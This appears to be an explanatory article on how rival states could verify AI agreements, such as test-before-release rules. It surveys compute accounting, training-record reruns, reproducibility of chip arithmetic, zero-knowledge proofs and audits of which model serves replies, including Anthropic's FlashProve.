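# Verifying AI Agreements Between Rival States: What Can Be Checked, How, and Why Rivals Might Build the Tools Together

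## What verifying an AI agreement means

Verification means checking whether another party's claims are true, usually to see whether it is keeping an agreement. Governments have begun to consider agreements on artificial intelligence that would limit what developers may build or require tests before a system is widely used. A state that complies with such an agreement falls behind if its rival signs but does not comply. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well (cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

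*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. If governments come to regard AI as decisive for their security, they will probably want to settle how to verify an agreement before they accept it.

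Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will release a large AI model, or let its companies release one, before the model has gone through a set of tests. The tests might measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. When A checks whether B has kept the agreement, A is the verifier and B is the prover. Each state plays both roles in an agreement like this.

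### Models, chips and computation

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means feeding data through it and adjusting the weights a little at each step, over weeks or months. The developer can later fine-tune the model, which changes the weights again, so the model on sale may differ slightly from the one that passed its tests. Inference means running the model, for example to answer a question.

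Large-scale training and inference both run on AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models require. Developers install thousands of them in data centres, with fast connections so that they can work on one model together. Most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one, and the building looks much the same either way, so a verifier cannot easily tell by looking which the chips are doing.

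Chips are nonetheless the easiest part of AI for a verifier to track. They are physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas data and code are easy to copy unnoticed. They also come from few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

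A training run is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give a figure of roughly 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion, for the most powerful systems as of that year. A compute threshold, which is an amount of computation above which a rule applies, would define "large" in the agreement between A and B. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define "large" more loosely, as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They leave the exact figure to policymakers, who would have to revise it over time.

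One cryptographic tool that comes up often in this field is the commitment, a short digital fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. Anyone who later obtains the file can recompute the fingerprint and see whether even one character has changed. B could give A a commitment to a model's weights on the day of the tests, then show at a later inspection that the model in use is the same one.

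A zero-knowledge proof would let B go further and prove that a particular computation ran as claimed, for instance that the tested weights produced a certain answer, without revealing anything to A except that the claim was true. But in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) judged that cryptographic methods of this kind were still far too inefficient for the largest training runs.

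### Checking a claim and discovering a fact

A verifier can more easily check whether B trained a model on a particular data set than discover what data B used. If B has provided a data set, a training program and perhaps some intermediate versions of the weights, A can arrange to repeat part of the training and see whether the result matches. An inspector who has only the finished weights has nothing to compare them with. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI models inadequate for verifying those workings to another party, so the inspector cannot count on working out the training data from the model itself.

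Much the same is true of chips. Harack and colleagues note that it is very hard to tell reliably what kind of task chips are doing, even with good data on hardware use and nobody trying to hide anything. If B declares the task first, A only has to check whether the data fit the declaration.

This is why proposals tend to begin by making the prover declare which chips it owns, what it ran on them, and which models resulted. A declaration gives the verifier specific claims that it can try to disprove. Refusing to cooperate also carries a risk for the prover, because the other side can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues point out that this is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

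Declarations do not entirely remove the open question, because the agreement between A and B covers every large model, including any that B has not declared. It is much harder for B to prove that it has no secret project than to prove that it has a capability, which it can demonstrate.

The best available answer relies on the fact that a state has a limited number of chips. Say B owns 100,000 AI chips, and A has confirmed that declared tasks account for all the computing that 98,000 of them could have done over the year. Any hidden work on B's chips must then fit within the capacity of the other 2,000. This reasoning holds only if the count of 100,000 is right, and the count will be too low if B has secretly made or bought more chips.

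### The four tasks

Baker and colleagues, three of the five at the US research organisation RAND, break verification down into four claims. They adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses so that, if all four of the following claims are true, a state cannot have used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the rules.

1. The prover did its declared work as claimed. B states that it trained a model with certain code on certain data, and that the answers its customers receive come from that model. It would be cheating here if it sent a tamer model to the tests than the one it put on sale.
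2. Declared models, data and code have the required properties. An honest declaration can still describe a violation. B might openly release a model that had skipped one of the tests and hope that A failed to notice. This is the task under which A examines the model itself.
3. Known data centres do nothing else. B might declare one model and use spare time on the same chips to train another.
4. No hidden data centres exist. B might put up a facility that it never reports, or assemble the equivalent from many small groups of chips in different places.

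A state that wants to cheat needs only one of these checks to fail, and will choose the one where it is least likely to get caught. So the chance that the whole arrangement catches a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest task. If A would detect a false declaration 95 times in 100 but a hidden data centre only 30 times in 100, its real figure is about 30, and more money spent on checking declarations buys almost nothing. (The approximation ignores small violations under several headings that add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against those by setting the threshold for each task lower than the threshold in the rule.)

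Not every agreement needs all four. If B had only promised A's scientists access to a particular model, A would want to know that the answers came from that model, but would not need to look for hidden data centres. The test-before-release rule is more demanding because it covers everything B releases.

Later work has adopted the same division. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, for instance, deals with gathering raw evidence on declared work and on the use of known data centres, but does not cover undeclared hardware. Baker and colleagues also describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

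### The assumed opponent

How rigorous a check must be depends on who is trying to evade it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments physically possess the chips and spend billions of dollars on AI and "potentially billions of dollars to subvert verification mechanisms". Against such governments, they want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

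They also warn that what AI companies do now is a poor guide to what a state could do. Companies train their largest models in a few big data centres because that is efficient. A government with something to hide might spread the work over many small ones and accept the inefficiency.

Shavit describes the prover as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes a state that openly abandons the agreement, since detecting the violation is then no longer the problem. A check can also work by deterrence, because a covert adversary that expects to be caught will not violate the agreement.

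Ordinary commercial security was not designed for verifying agreements between rival states. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the protections in current AI chips are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but doubts they would survive a determined effort by the United States or China. Experts disagree about whether hardware that could survive one can be built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

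Past treaties did not offer certainty either. Testifying in 1988 on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, US Secretary of State George Shultz said there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted by Harack and colleagues). He still thought the treaty's successive layers of procedures were good enough.

### Checking without giving away secrets

A could check most directly whether B tested the right model by examining the model itself. But B will not agree to give A a copy of the weights, because A would then have the model and any economic or military advantage it confers. Harack and colleagues regard this tension between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. The same tension affected UN weapons inspections in Iraq, which Saddam Hussein obstructed because he feared that inspectors would expose his security apparatus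 to foreign powers, who could use the knowledge to attack his regime.

A check can also reveal information unrelated to the agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors who come to count chips may learn what security systems a data centre uses. The side being checked gives away whatever the check reveals beyond compliance, except what the other side's spies already know. However, the same paper argues that developing some of these checks probably does little to advance AI itself, which is one reason rivals might work on them together.

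A also has secrets to protect, including its tests. Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may require questions that contain some of that knowledge. And if B sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to pass them without making it less dangerous.

Both sides therefore need a way to run A's questions on B's model without either seeing the other's material. Harack describes a method in which both sides read the testing program beforehand, the program runs on each side's private data, and only the result comes out, which might be as little as "pass" or "fail". The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated this kind of exchange. Using a program has a clear advantage over sending a human inspector, who would inevitably remember the private material.

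### Keeping the rule and being safer

Even with perfect verification, A would know only that B had kept the rule, not whether the rule makes anyone safer. Baker and colleagues carefully separate these two questions. A verifier can check a technical rule such as "No model above X FLOP without test Y", but nobody knows how to directly check the policy goal, "No model that helps terrorists".

This gap can come from the tests or from the threshold. The tests may miss what they are meant to detect. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The threshold may also be in the wrong place, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Shavit noted that existing methods could not reliably predict a model's particular capabilities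 from the scale of its training. A small model, or a modest amount of fine-tuning on a large one, can lead to serious harm while staying well below the threshold.

Scher and Thiergart would prefer to require a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe, but they think AI safety is too poorly understood for anyone to specify one well. They use a compute threshold because it at least makes verification tractable. The threshold will not stay useful indefinitely, because as chips get faster and training methods more efficient, the same capability takes less computation and more actors can reach it unnoticed. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot hold back a given capability forever. They think it should be used to monitor the newest systems, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

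### A short history

The field is young. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) collected ways for developers to support claims about their systems that others might verify. Amodo's newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates the field to that paper, which came out a month before GPT-3. In 2023 Shavit designed a scheme for verifying large training runs, in which chips would occasionally record the weights in their memory, developers would keep a transcript of the training, and governments would track the supply of chips. Longer surveys followed. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods in 2024, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse. Scher and Thiergart's report came out that November, and reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues came out in July 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares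 eight proposals for international agreements that specify verification or enforcement measures in substantial detail, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. Building and testing have gone more slowly. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still described many of the technologies they relied on as unbuilt or never stress-tested.

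## Checking a declared training run

Suppose B declares that it trained a new model with certain code on a certain data set, using 10^25 FLOP. A could check the claim by repeating the whole run, but this would take as much computing as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that audited every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. Practical methods repeat only small parts of the run, or test its results in some way that takes less computing. They work only if B has fixed its account of the run before it learns which parts A will check.

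### Snapshots on the chip, records in the data centre

Shavit's 2023 scheme starts on the chip. A large model does not fit in the memory of one AI chip, so the developer splits the weights across several. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, each chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly interrupts the work and copies the weights then in memory. B keeps the copy. The chip computes a commitment to it, which it either stores where only the firmware can write or signs and sends to a server that A trusts. Because the timing is random, B cannot prepare for a snapshot.

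A snapshot is useful because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a particular set of millions of weights is in practice the result of one training history. B should be able to produce that history. B keeps a training record for every run, which Shavit calls a transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs.

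At first, B gives A only commitments to the record. Shavit suggests that B also commit to its data and settings before training begins. B cannot know then what weights the run will produce or when the chips will copy them, so it cannot invent a false history that matches them.

A then inspects chips picked at random from a list of those B owns. It confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored commitments. For each commitment, B must supply a record of the training that led to the snapshot. The two sides load the record into a computing facility that both trust, confirm that it matches the earlier commitments, and rerun a few of the segments between checkpoints. If the results match, A accepts the record and can run a program on it to check whether the training run obeyed the rule, for example by staying under the compute threshold or excluding code for attacking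 computer systems from the data.

Shavit also worked out how many chips A would need to inspect. If B owns 100,000 H100s, and A wants a 90% chance of finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, roughly 770 inspections a year are enough. For a run the size of GPT-3, which took about thirty times less computation, A would need some 24,000, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. That is work for about 230 inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. (A snapshot from before the run passed the threshold is not incriminating, so strictly speaking the guarantee covers runs that reach at least twice the limit.)

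These figures assume that A can tell a true record from a false one. Shavit defined that problem carefully but did not solve it, and most later work on training runs has tried to.

### Rerunning parts of the record

The idea of rerunning segments comes from disputes over model ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was designed to let a model's owner prove that they trained it, for instance after someone steals a copy. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each step, a fingerprint of those examples, and the settings.

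The verifier first checks that the starting weights are random, using a standard statistical test. In the paper's experiments, this test detected training after about seven steps on a small image classifier and after a single step on a larger one. If the model started from another model's weights, the owner must also show a record for that model. Shavit wants a similar rule for agreements between states, so that all the computation in a long training run counts toward one total.

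Next the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and reruns the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data. Honest training mostly moves the weights by small amounts, and Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see in large moves. A segment matches if the rerun ends within a set distance of the recorded weights.

The verifier has to work in segments because repeating a whole training run can produce a very different network, even under the same conditions. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, settings and data order. The gap between the two resulting networks was 96% of the distance between two networks trained independently. When the researchers reran single steps from the recorded weights, the gap was about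 0.1%. With one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many developers save anyway, the gap was still well below that of the full repeat.

Jia and colleagues also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. But Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that other researchers have since forged records that pass the original check, using less computation than honest training would take.

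An agreement between states is a harder case still. Jia and colleagues considered an outsider who has a stolen model but not its training history, and who wants to save money. B trained the model itself, so it knows the true history, and it might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to conceal what it did.

### Tying the record to the data

Choi and colleagues took on this harder case and set two conditions for the record. It must be faithful, meaning that the declared training leads to the declared weights. It must also be unique, meaning that B cannot find a second, equally legitimate record that uses different data but leads to the same weights. Baker and colleagues later adopted the same conditions for declared computing work in general.

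To make the record unique, Choi and colleagues remove most of B's control over the randomness in training. B computes a fingerprint of its whole data set, combines it with a short random number it chooses, and uses the result as a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If B changes a single character in the data, it gets different starting weights and a completely different order. B therefore cannot adjust the data afterward to suit weights it already has.

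To test whether the record is faithful, they use a side effect of training. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. For a given example, the size of the effect is

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. The effect is strongest at the first checkpoint after the model saw the example, and then it fades. So if B claims that the model trained on certain pages between its eighth and ninth checkpoints, A can run several checkpoints on those pages and see whether the ninth stands out. A does not have to repeat any training to do this, and a sample of 1% of the data is enough. The new tests cost about 1.3% of the original training computation, which makes it affordable to apply them to every segment.

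The main experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the run B has declared. Memorisation peaked where expected, and in the Pythia models, whose developers published the exact order of the training data, the pattern was clearer in larger models, over a range from 70 million to a billion weights. It was weaker towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. The test could also detect when the trainer had skipped some of the declared data, even as little as 5%.

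The memorisation test cannot find data that B left out of the record, because A does not know what to test for. Rerunning the segment can reveal such data. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared programming code to one segment, the rerun produced weights measurably different from the recorded ones. But A has to pick the right segment to rerun, and a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape notice. They say that their methods are not provably robust and that they expect others to find new attacks.

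A can run further plausibility tests. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the performance of successive checkpoints follows scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computation used to train it, and that the code is structured like ordinary training code. Shavit points out that A need not reveal all of its tests. B then has to commit to a record without knowing how A will examine it, much as states deal with a nuclear inspectorate that does not disclose all its methods.

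### Why honest reruns differ

Jia and colleagues' repeat run drifted from the original because of rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, even when the computer makes no mistake. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

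AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different chips split them differently, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. Even on a single chip, the data's layout in memory can change the order of addition, according to *Verde* (2025). Each training step starts from the slightly different result of the previous one, so the differences grow. Because of this nondeterminism, a rerun of an honest segment usually will not reproduce the recorded weights exactly.

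The simplest remedy is to accept a tolerance. A segment passes if the rerun ends close enough to the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance by rerunning segments of a training run that the verifier had done itself. *OVIG* (2026) likewise allows for small differences between an honest developer's chips and those of the committee that reruns the work. Honest provers fail if the tolerance is too tight, and small undeclared changes pass if it is too loose. A can reduce the error by shortening the segments, but B then has to store more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes for a large model.

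Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, eliminated the tolerance by recording how the trainer's machine rounded. The trainer and verifier both calculate with more digits than they need and then round. Their results nearly always match, and can differ only when a value falls almost exactly halfway. For example, one chip might get 100.4999 and round down while another gets 100.5001 and rounds up. The trainer logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way. This method exactly reproduced the training of two models on three different Nvidia chips. The larger model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

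Since then, several groups have tried to make every chip produce the same result. *Verde* introduces a library called RepOps, which rewrites common AI model operations so that additions happen in the same order on any hardware. *OPEN-1B* comes with a tool that can repeat any step of one model's pretraining (the long first phase of training) on Nvidia chips, ordinary PC processors or Apple computers. This goes further than the usual deterministic mode in AI software, which guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

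Fixing the order can slow the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites one attempt, for running finished models, that cut the speed of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a model's computation, by about 20%. *CertiSum* (2026) avoids much of the slowdown by using a number format with so few digits that the chip can often hold the sum without rounding, in which case the order makes no difference. (In the example above, a machine that kept four digits would get 100.8 either way.) The paper reports training that matches bit for bit on AMD and Nvidia chips and is often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

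Developers want reproducible training for their own purposes, such as finding bugs, so A and B may not have to pay for all of this work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. A verifier with the same chips and software should then get exactly the recorded weights, but a verifier with different chips might not.

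### How many segments to rerun

A can afford to rerun only a small part of the record. If a share f of the segments is false and A picks one at random, it misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. If it picks k segments, it misses every time with probability (1 − f)^k. Its chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 5% and k = 60, this is about 95%. The formula does not depend on the total number of segments. Sixty segments are 6% of a record with 1,000 and 0.6% of one with 10,000, so the check takes less work when B divides the run more finely, although B must then store more checkpoints.

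The chance of catching B is much lower when the violation is small. If only 1% of the segments are false, 60 reruns catch B 45% of the time, and A needs about 300 to get back to 95%. If B has falsified one segment in 10,000, 60 reruns will find it about once in 170 audits. Choi and colleagues accept as unavoidable that a check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a record that is false in only a few places. This may not matter much for a compute threshold, since a prover that wants to hide a large amount of training must falsify much of the record. It matters more if the rule forbids training on a small but dangerous set of data.

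B must also be unable to predict which segments A will choose. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the random draw depends on a number, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain, that does not exist until B has committed to its checkpoints.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If nondeterminism makes one honest segment in a hundred fall outside the tolerance, an audit of 60 segments will produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. Two governments that already distrust each other would find that rate hard to accept, which is a good reason to want exact reproduction even if it slows training somewhat. Otherwise A would have to loosen the tolerance or agree to investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone.

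Nguyen and colleagues tested their version on 2,700 training runs, some honest and some not. Reruns caught fabricated segments at roughly the rate the formula predicts. They also tried to screen runs with less computation, using statistics that the trainer reports for each step. This worked against some kinds of tampering, but statistics alone could not distinguish well-made fabrications from honest runs. The whole procedure rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

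But their networks had at most 500,000 weights, and the verifier did a complete training run for comparison, so verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model. No verifier could do that for a frontier model, so only the spot-checks, which took less than 1.5 seconds each, are likely to be practical at that scale.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The trainer fine-tuned it by adjusting a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and then sealed the record. Ten points were drawn at random for checking. The first seven replayed correctly, and the verifier stopped at the eighth, having rerun 34 steps in all. This is encouraging, but fine-tuning an adapter takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train the underlying model. Scher and Thiergart rate partially rerunning declared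 work as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

### Proofs without rerunning

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, B would publish commitments to its data and weights, and a proof that the declared procedure produces those weights from that data. A could check the proof in a fraction of a second without rerunning any of the training, and B would not have to bring its record to a shared facility.

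Such a proof takes a great deal of computation to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for so long, often involves randomness, and carries its state forward from step to step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early practical systems could handle little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The largest network it names for which someone has proved complete training steps is VGG-11, an image classifier with eleven layers. The system used, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes for each step. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment would take about six months to prove, and the actual time would be longer because a step of GPT-2 is a good deal harder to prove than a step of VGG-11. B's declared run is more than a million times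 larger than that experiment.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove, because the proof has to cover changes only to a small adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of 16.8 seconds per step for its smaller adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take almost two days to prove. The proof of a single step is about 220 kilobytes, and the final proof is about 4.1 megabytes, which a laptop can verify in under a fifth of a second. The proof does not cover how the developer trained the original model.

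Some recent systems prove something easier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every training step was correct from proofs that the finished model has some property. Liang and colleagues built one of the second kind. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. The cost does not depend on how long the training lasted, so the numbers look much better: 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. (These times are for the main operations, measured separately, and not for a complete proof.)

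A proof like this is of little use for checking a compute threshold, though, because it shows how well the model performs, but A wanted to know how much computation and what data went into it. Liang and colleagues describe proving the full training process of a modern language model as prohibitively expensive. Shavit's 2023 judgement still holds, and for now A will have to rely on reruns.

### Reinforcement learning and other runs

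All these methods are easiest to apply when the training data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the data during training. It attempts a task, such as writing a program, receives a score, and learns from its own attempts. B therefore cannot commit to this data in advance or use it to derive the starting weights and the data order. Neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues solved this problem. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but they say that it does not apply to reinforcement learning.

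This is a serious gap, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning and programming. Shavit suggests that a rule might limit the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning. Under such a rule, A would most need to check the training that is hardest to rerun.

B could log all of the model's attempts, and A could recompute the resulting weight updates. But A would also have to check that the model really made those attempts, which means repeating inference as well as training. Nondeterminism is a problem here too. Developers often use one program to generate the attempts and another to learn from them, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* explains that the two can assign different probabilities to the same word even when they run the same model. *CertiSum* lists exact agreement between the two programs as one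 use of its method, and such agreement would presumably also make an audit easier.

Even a complete and truthful record is evidence only about the run it describes, so A must still rule out other runs, on the declared chips or on hidden ones. Shavit's snapshots narrow this gap considerably, because B needs a matching record for every snapshot A finds, including those from small runs. But people also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from taking snapshots, and the guarantee holds only for the chips B allows A to monitor. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs.

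Baker and colleagues also propose requiring a declared training history for any model that B runs on a large scale. B could still train a model in secret, but it would be less useful because B could not openly offer it to millions of customers.

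## Checking which model is in use and what its tests showed

After B's model passes its tests, A still has to check whether B's customers are getting that model. A cannot tell from reading the replies, because a smaller model, or the same model run at lower numerical precision, can write text that looks just as good.

An inspector can compare the weights on a server with the commitment B made on the day of the tests, but that checks only one machine at one moment. To learn which model B used between visits, A has to check the model's replies.

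### Repeating a sample of replies

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The serving software then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A number called a seed determines the random draws, so anyone who has the weights, the complete prompt, the settings and the seed can repeat them.

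A could pick some of B's replies at random and have them rerun with the committed weights. The rerun is much faster than the original work because the reply already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens at once and check whether the model would have chosen each one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on untrusted computers, whose output the developers audited up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated it. The computers' owners did not know which batches the developers would check, so they had a reason to do all of them properly. A could audit B's training in the same way, to confirm that a model made the attempts in B's reinforcement learning log.

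The audit needs a tolerance because, when two tokens are almost equally likely, an honest server may choose one and the rerun the other. *DiFR* (2025) therefore treats the check as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the provider used the declared model and settings, and any differences are harmless numerical noise, or it changed something, such as the weights, their precision or the sampling settings. The verifier scores how far the replies diverge from its own predictions and raises an alarm if the score is too high.

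Suppose honest servers disagree with the rerun at 0.5% of positions, and a substituted model at 5%. In 1,000 tokens, A would expect about 5 disagreements from an honest server and about 50 from the substituted model. If A raises the alarm at 20 disagreements, it will wrongly accuse an honest server, or miss a substitution, less than once in a million tests, provided the disagreements are independent. A model that differs only slightly from the tested one disagrees with the rerun only slightly more often than an honest server does, so A needs many more tokens to detect it. *DiFR* reports that 300 tokens of output are enough to distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original with almost no errors.

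The provider can make the audit more sensitive by also saving some of the intermediate numbers from its computation. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, storing these numbers directly takes 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduces a compact fingerprint that takes only 258 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Unlike a commitment, the fingerprint still matches if the numbers have changed only a little. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, but a government trying to evade the check would be a much harder test.

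Whoever does the rerun must hold the weights, the full text and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a company that keeps its weights secret never have them. A is in the same position, so the rerun would have to take place in a computing facility that both sides have secured. The texts could also be sensitive, since they include conversations between B's citizens and the model. For a public service, A can avoid that problem by sending its own requests and checking the replies, as long as B cannot tell A's requests from anyone else's.

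### FlashProve, a proof for each reply

With a zero-knowledge proof, A would need neither the weights nor the shared facility. Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced a reply, and tested it on a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic released the code with a technical paper, *FlashProve: Hash-based proofs of LLM inference at 400 billion parameters*, and a post by Rinberg, Allain and colleagues, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the post lists checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" among the possible uses.

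The test used Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released openly. It is a mixture of experts, meaning each token passes through only part of the network, here about 17 billion of the weights. The procedure has four steps.

1. The provider converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. A cryptographic proof concerns exact relations between whole numbers, whereas an ordinary model works with rounded decimals.
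2. The provider computes a commitment to the converted weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests, after which the provider must do it again. Customers download a 6.5-megabyte file, once.
3. For each request, the proving program runs the converted model on a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens and produces a proof of about 19 megabytes. An Nvidia H100 gets through about 110 tokens a second, so a full stretch takes a little over nine seconds of its time.
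4. Anyone who has the commitment, the request, the reply and the proof can check them on an ordinary processor. The check takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and does not reveal the weights.

These figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, which also compares FlashProve with ordinary use. Anthropic's baseline was the GPU time that vLLM, a common program for running models, needs to process the same text. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much across its runs and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for VerInf, an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. On those numbers, FlashProve is still more than 5,000 times faster than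 VerInf.

Proving every reply would take too much GPU time for any provider, but A needs proofs for only a sample. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9% to the GPU time B spends reading prompts. As with rerun training segments, if 5% of B's replies come from the wrong model and a proof always exposes such a reply, checking 60 random replies will catch B about 95% of the time. One H100 could produce those 60 proofs in less than ten minutes. A must pick the sample after B has sent its replies.

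However, a proof does not always expose a wrong reply. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that greedy decoding would put next after the stretch of text, and two different models will often choose the same one. If they differ at 30% of positions, a proof exposes a wrong reply only 30% of the time, and A needs about 200 proofs rather than 60. A would do better to check every token of the reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic tried this and measured no difference in speed.

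### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

The biggest difficulty is that the proof covers a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which hardly anyone serves. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports Anthropic's comparison of the converted model with the ordinary 16-bit model. On two sets of text, their most likely next tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports that Anthropic scored 192 replies from ordinary inference and that none matched the converted model's most likely token at every position. An honest provider that serves its model in the usual way would therefore fail an exact check.

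B could get around this by serving the converted model to its customers. Otherwise A could use FlashProve's looser setting, which accepts tokens that are not the model's first choice, up to a limit. A pass then means only that the model could plausibly have written the reply. Ticong notes that a pass does not establish how the text was generated, and how strong the evidence is depends on the limit.

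FlashProve has other gaps, whose importance depends on the agreement. It does not check random sampling, which most chat services use, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as valid. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, and 1,024 tokens is much shorter than a real conversation, let alone a long programming task. It hides the weights but not the architecture (the arrangement and size of the network's layers), which B might well regard as secret. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

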